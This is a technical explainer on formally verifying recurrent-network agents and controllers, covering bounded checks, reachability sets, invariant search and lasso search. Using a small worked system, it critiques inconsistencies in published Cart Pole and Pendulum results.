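- **Returning:** at every point in the first t steps, the agent will be near a landmark again within t steps.

The tests went up to t = 9, so they looked as far as 18 steps ahead. Solving time grew almost exponentially with t.

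The reported verdicts can't be right as printed. According to the formulas and the text, staying holds and returning fails, but staying implies returning. If the agent is near a landmark from step i to step i + t, and i is at most t, then it is near one at step t. Every window of t steps that begins at or before step t includes step t, so each of those windows has a step at which the agent is near a landmark. The two formulas were most likely swapped, since the sentence that introduces them describes them in the opposite order. If so, the agents keep returning to landmarks without staying there. Until someone reruns the test, its results are better evidence of solving times than of how the agents behave.

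In the 2023 interview with SAIL, Hosseini said later work would aim to scale better, which a moon rover would need, and to cover a wider range of agents in multi-agent environments. The 2025 paper made progress on both, but its largest examples are still simple simulations over a few steps.

### Other methods for a fixed number of steps

Other groups avoid unrolling by computing with sets of states. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses star sets. A star set consists of a centre point and several directions, with linear constraints on how far you can move along each. A linear layer turns one star set into another. A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative splits a star set in two, much as the sign of each input divided the two-step problem into cases.

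Tran and colleagues' exact method ran ten times faster than RNSVerify, the 2019 tool, and an approximate version ran 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier tools. In the worst case, the exact method needs 2^(Tn) stars for n hidden units and T steps. These figures don't show how it would perform on the problems above, because they test an RNN on its own, checking whether small changes to a given sequence of inputs can change its output. Each input can then vary independently of the memory, so the method adds the set of possible inputs to the set of possible memories. In a closed loop, the next observation depends on what the agent did, so the same addition would combine memories and observations from different runs.

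*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) does handle the loop. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which are sets described partly by yes/no variables, so one set can have several separate pieces. As in adaptive splitting, only a ReLU whose input may have either sign gets such a variable. The method is exact, and it also works backwards, from an unsafe region to all the starting points that lead there. In the small system without errors, x is below -0.2 after two steps exactly when it starts below -0.8. A MILP solver would normally return just one of these starting points. With the full set, an engineer can see how much of the starting region is dangerous.

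The user can also limit the number of yes/no variables. Zhang and Xu's method then keeps the ReLUs with the largest triangles exact and replaces the others with their triangles, which contain all their possible values. If a ReLU's input lies between α and β, with zero in between, its triangle has an area of -αβ/2. In the small system, the first ReLU's input lies between -1 and 1, so its triangle has an area of 0.5. The second ReLU's input lies between -0.5 and 0.7, so its triangle has an area of 0.175. With a limit of one variable, the method would approximate the second ReLU.

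The paper's main example is a system of two carts with springs. One RNN with 4 memory units models the carts and another with 8 controls them. The exact sets need 3, 5, 6 and 9 yes/no variables for the second to fifth states, which is few for a system that uses 12 memory units at every step. But the paper reports no running times, so the results can't be compared with those for Lunar Lander. The example also has no uncertainty, and the RNN that models the carts adds error unnecessarily, because the carts' equations are linear and a MILP could include them directly.

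In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimate safety instead of computing exact answers. They argue that exact methods take too much computation and that a verdict of "unsafe" is often uninformative, since one unsafe agent may fail far more often than another. Their method fixes an observation and estimates what share of the memories the agent could have when it sees that observation lead to a bad action. If the small system's agent sees x = 0.2 and an action above 0.6 counts as bad, the bad memories are those above 0.8. The method samples memories from the agent's runs and trains a classifier to reject memories that could not occur.

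Sampling scales well because the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network. By a standard statistical bound, about 26,500 independent samples are enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. But sampling can miss rare failures. If one memory in a million leads to a bad action, that many samples will probably include no such memory, while an exact method would find one if it finished. Marzari and Marchesini also examine one decision at a time, so a low estimate does not show that an agent stays safe over the next ten steps.

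## Proving that a property holds for all time

Bounded checks cannot prove a claim such as "x always stays within ±1", however many are run. Suppose a system starts at x = 0 and adds 0.001 to x at every step. The check "x is at most 1" passes at every step up to 1,000 and fails at step 1,001, so a user who stopped at step 1,000 could wrongly conclude from 1,000 correct checks that the claim holds. A bounded check can disprove the claim by finding one run that violates it, but proving the claim requires an argument that covers every step at once.

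### Why no algorithm decides every case

In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide every unbounded property, even for agents without memory in environments without uncertainty. Their proof makes the environment simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The environment stores the tape as two real numbers, one whose decimal digits represent the symbols to the left of the machine's head and one whose digits represent those to the right. It moves the head by shifting a digit from one number to the other, and the agent plays no part in the computation. The property "the machine eventually reaches its accepting state" holds exactly when the machine halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a machine halts for every machine.

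Hosseini and colleagues proved the same for their wider class of systems in 2025. Their proof relies on earlier work showing that RNNs can simulate any Turing machine. The RNN does the computing, and the environment only returns each action as the next observation.

They also point out a mistake in the full version of the earlier proof, which uses a ReLU network to read off the first digit of a number. The first digit jumps from 0 to 1 to 2, but a ReLU network computes a continuous function, which can't jump. They are right, but the theorem still holds. The tape has only the symbols 0, 1 and 2, so if z is ten times the stored number, z always lies between 0 and 0.223, between 1 and 1.223, or between 2 and 2.223. A continuous function can give the right digit on all three ranges by rising in the gaps between them. For example, min(1, ReLU(3z - 4)) is 0 on the first two ranges and 1 on the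 third.

Both proofs need numbers with unlimited digits. A program that uses 64-bit numbers has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle every question about it. But the 2019 pendulum system, with two state variables and 16 hidden units, would have up to 2^1152 states. In practice, a sound method for unbounded properties has to answer "unknown" in some cases, and its usefulness depends on how many it can settle.

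### Checking every action the agent could take

Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 method works with the set of states that the property allows. It first collects every action the agent could take after any history of allowed observations. A MILP solver then checks whether any of these actions, taken in any allowed state, can lead out of the set. If none can, the property holds at every step of any run that starts in an allowed state.

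In the small system, let the allowed set be |x| ≤ 1. An agent that observes x = 1 at every step has a memory of 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2, so its actions lie in [0, 2]. The next x is 0.5x - 0.3a, which can be as low as -0.5 - 0.6 = -1.1 and as high as 0.5. Since -1.1 is outside the allowed set, the check fails, although x never leaves [-1, 1]. If each unit of action pushed x down by 0.2 instead of 0.3, the range would be [-0.9, 0.5] and the proof would succeed. The method is sound but, as the failed check shows, not complete, so a property may still hold when the method returns "False".

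As with interval bounds, the worst case combines values that cannot occur together, here an action near 2 with x = -1. Keeping x and the memory h together in one MILP avoids this, because at x = -1 even h = 2 gives an action of ReLU(1 - 1) = 0. From any state with |x| ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ h ≤ 2, the next x lies between -0.5 and 0.2 and the next h between 0 and 2. The next state is therefore in the same set, so the property holds for all time. The argument also holds with the errors of up to 0.05 per step from the previous section, which widen the range of the next x only to [-0.55, 0.25].

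The printed algorithm needs two repairs. It never checks that the initial states are allowed, so it could approve a system that starts in a state that isn't. It also uses the set of allowed states where it needs the set of possible memories. In the small system, this gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the agent's actions, but the action reaches 1.75 after the agent observes x = 1 three times.

### Searching for an inductive invariant

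The set with |x| ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 is an inductive invariant because it contains every starting state and no step leads out of it. If every state in such a set satisfies a property, the property always holds. Finding a suitable set is the hard part, and the 2025 algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues searches for one from two directions.

One search grows a set from the initial states. It adds the states that the system can reach after one step, then after two, and stops when a step brings nothing new. In the small system, a positive start s leads to these states:

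| Step | x | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2s | s |
| 2 | -0.11s | 0.7s |
| 3 | -0.127s | 0.24s |
| 4 | -0.0635s | 0 |

After four steps the memory is 0 and x is between -1 and 1, so the system is back in its set of initial states. If x starts negative, the agent never acts and the system returns to that set after one step. The search therefore succeeds at depth 4 and proves that |x| ≤ 1 always holds.

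Interval bounds succeed even sooner, at depth 2. In the previous section they gave x in [-0.8, 0.5] after one step and [-0.7, 0.25] after two, with the memory in [0, 1] both times. The second box lies inside the first, so the search can stop. The looseness of the bounds helps here, though it is a drawback when predicting where x will be at a given step.

An exact search can also go on forever. If x starts between 0.5 and 1, the memory is 0 from step 4 onwards and x halves at every step, so the search keeps reaching new ranges closer to zero. The user can solve this by widening the starting range to [-1, 1], even though the property is harder to satisfy with more starting values.

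The other search starts with the set of all states in the model, whether or not a run can reach them, and shrinks it by computing where those states lead after one step, two steps and so on. If all the resulting states satisfy the property at some depth, and the runs from the initial states have satisfied it up to then, the property always holds. Suppose the small system's model allows x between -2 and 2 and a memory between 0 and 4. After one step, x lies between -1 and 0.4, which proves |x| ≤ 1. This method is demanding because even starting states that the user has ruled out must lead to good behaviour within a few steps.

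This algorithm also omits the check on the initial states. A run can start at x = 1, but the algorithm would still return True for "|x| is always at most 0.6", because x is within that limit from the first step onwards.

### Refuting "eventually"

Unlike "always" properties, "eventually" properties can be proved by bounded checks but not refuted. Showing that every run reaches a goal within k steps proves the property, but a run that hasn't reached the goal by then may still reach it later. To refute the property, Hosseini and colleagues use lasso search, which looks for a run that avoids the goal and returns to an earlier state with the same memory. Such a run can repeat its loop forever without reaching the goal.

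In the small system, the property "x eventually falls below zero" fails from only one starting point, x = 0. There the agent does nothing, and the system stays at x = 0 with an empty memory. Random testing would almost certainly miss this case, but a lasso search finds it in one step.

The printed algorithm, however, compares sets of states instead of following single runs. It returns False as soon as the states at one step overlap with those at an earlier step. For example, every run satisfies "eventually |x| ≤ 0.1" within four steps. But a run from -1 moves to -0.5, which is also a possible starting state, so the sets overlap after one step and the algorithm wrongly returns False. The correct test requires a single run to repeat a state, which a MILP can express by setting the variables of two steps equal.

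Together, the methods can settle some cases of each of these properties:

| Property | To prove it | To refute it |
|---|---|---|
| C always holds | invariant | bounded check |
| C eventually holds | bounded check | lasso, or an invariant in which C never holds |
| C2 eventually holds, and C1 holds until then | bounded check | bounded check, lasso or invariant |
| C1 holds up to and including the first time C2 does, or forever if C2 never does | bounded check or invariant | bounded check or lasso |

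### The Cart Pole experiment

Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on Cart Pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent observes the cart's position and the pole's angle. The property is that the angle never exceeds a limit ε and the cart always stays within 1 of the centre. They trained three agents and searched to a depth of at most 9, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

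| Agent | ε = π/40 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/20 | ε = π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 | violation, depth 2, 2.7 s | violation, depth 1, 2.3 s | violation, depth 1, 2.0 s | violation, depth 1, 2.3 s |
| One layer of 32 | growing search succeeds, depth 3, 41.3 s | timeout, depth 9 | no invariant, depth 8, 7,571.2 s | timeout, depth 9 |
| Two layers of 16 | shrinking search succeeds, depth 1, 9.8 s | shrinking search succeeds, depth 1, 5.3 s | shrinking search succeeds, depth 1, 9.3 s | growing search succeeds, depth 2, 11.7 s |

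They conclude that the two-layer agent "is guaranteed to keep the pole balanced indefinitely". This would be the paper's most important result, but every row of the table contains a contradiction.

For the 16-unit agent, an angle that exceeds π/30 after one step also exceeds π/40, so the agent can't stay within the tighter limit until step 2. For the two-layer agent, a set of states that stays within π/20 also stays within π/10, so the last search should have stopped at depth 1 like the others. A printing error that reversed the four columns would explain both conflicts.

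Reversing the columns doesn't make the 32-unit agent's results consistent. The growing search doesn't depend on ε, so if it found every reachable state by depth 3 for one limit, it did so for all of them, and no new state could appear at depth 8. Yet the search for π/20 stopped at depth 8 without an invariant, which the algorithm does only when it finds a violation.

The successes reported for the shrinking search are also impossible under the algorithm as described. At depth 1 it tests the set of all states, which includes carts up to 4.8 from the centre, but the property requires carts to be within 1. Greater depth would not have helped, because a step in the standard simulator lasts 0.02 seconds and a stationary cart at 4.8 can't come close to the centre in nine steps.

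The table also conflicts with the standard simulator, in which the first push changes only the speeds of the cart and pole, and their positions change one step later. The pole's angle after one step is therefore the same for all three agents in the simulator, but in the table one agent breaks the π/10 limit at that step and another stays within it. The experiment needs to be rerun before anyone relies on the guarantee.

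### The Pendulum experiment

The test of "eventually" was whether a pendulum always gets to within ε of its full upright height, for ε = 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. The three agents had, respectively, one layer of 10 units, one layer of 20 and two layers of 10, and the search went up to 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the 12 cases.

The search took much longer for larger agents. It took between 32 and 183 seconds per case for the 10-unit agent and between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds for the 20-unit agent. For the two-layer agent, it took 8,626 seconds at ε = 0.15 and timed out in the other three cases. Hosseini and colleagues report that the 10-unit agent performed worst at the task.

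The depths for that agent can't all be right either. Its first three searches ended at depths 15, 13 and 19, with each goal harder to reach than the last. A harder goal can't take fewer steps to prove, so the first two results can't both be proofs. If either is a refutation, the loop that avoids its goal also avoids the harder third goal, so the third search should have ended at that depth or earlier, not at 19.

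The time span also limits what a proof could cover. Twenty steps last one second. In that time, with the allowed torque of 2, an agent can add at most about two thirds of the energy that a pendulum hanging at rest needs to reach the easiest of the four heights. A proof within 20 steps therefore can't include a start from hanging at rest, which is the hardest part of the swing-up task.

### Bounding the memory as a function of time

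Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, applied invariants to RNNs before Lomuscio's group did. They replace each memory unit with an ordinary input and add an input for the time t, so the network gains only one neuron however long the run, instead of being copied for every step. They then look for lower and upper limits on each memory unit that grow in proportion to t - 1. A verifier for feed-forward networks checks that if the limits hold at one step, they hold at the next, and then uses them to check the property itself.

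For the small system's agent with observations in [-1, 1], the tightest upper limit of this form is t - 1. It holds at the start, when the memory is 0. If the memory is at most t - 1 at step t, the next memory is at most 0.5(t - 1) + 1, which never exceeds t, the limit for the next step. But the limit keeps growing and reaches 180 at step 181, while the true memory never reaches 2.

Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on networks that identify a speaker from a voice sample, checking whether small changes to the input could raise the runner-up's score to at least that of the correct speaker. On a small network with 180 steps, their tool finished in 2.5 seconds, whereas RNSVerify, the 2019 unrolling tool, had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks, their tool proved 1,919 of 2,850 cases and left the rest undecided, with a median time of 5.39 seconds.

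The tool leaves some cases undecided because its limits are loose. For the network with eight memory units, it proved all 25 cases at two steps, five at three steps and only two at each length from four to 20. Jacoby and colleagues marked the few entries where a longer run was easier to prove than a shorter one and traced them to numerical instability, but the Cart Pole table has no such note.

These results don't carry over directly to agents because, like the star-set tests, they concern an RNN on its own. Each voice input stays within 0.01 of a fixed point, whatever the network outputs. Each case also has a maximum number of steps, so the proofs cover long runs but not all time.

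### Safe actions first, network second

Another approach analyzes the physics separately from the network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes one such method, called VerSAILLE. An engineer first uses a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a range of actions keeps the system safe forever. A network verifier then checks that the controller always chooses an action in that range. Any network that passes has the same guarantee. The method has worked on benchmarks for aircraft collision avoidance.

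In the small system, a non-negative action a keeps x within [-1, 1] as long as a is at most (1 + 0.5x)/0.3, a limit that rises from 1.67 at x = -1 to 5 at x = 1. With a memory between 0 and 2, the agent's action is 0 at x = -1, at most 2 at x = 1, and below the limit in between. For an agent with memory, the network check has to cover every memory that can occur, so the user still needs an invariant for the memory.

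Hosseini and colleagues write that their framework also covers state-space models such as Mamba, a newer kind of network that carries a memory from step to step, but their experiments use only RNNs. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) describes formal verification of these models as largely unexplored. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such model, whether some input leads to a given behaviour. The proof again builds a computer inside the network, this time a Minsky machine, which uses a few counters instead of a tape. Mamba also uses exponential functions, which a MILP can represent only approximately.
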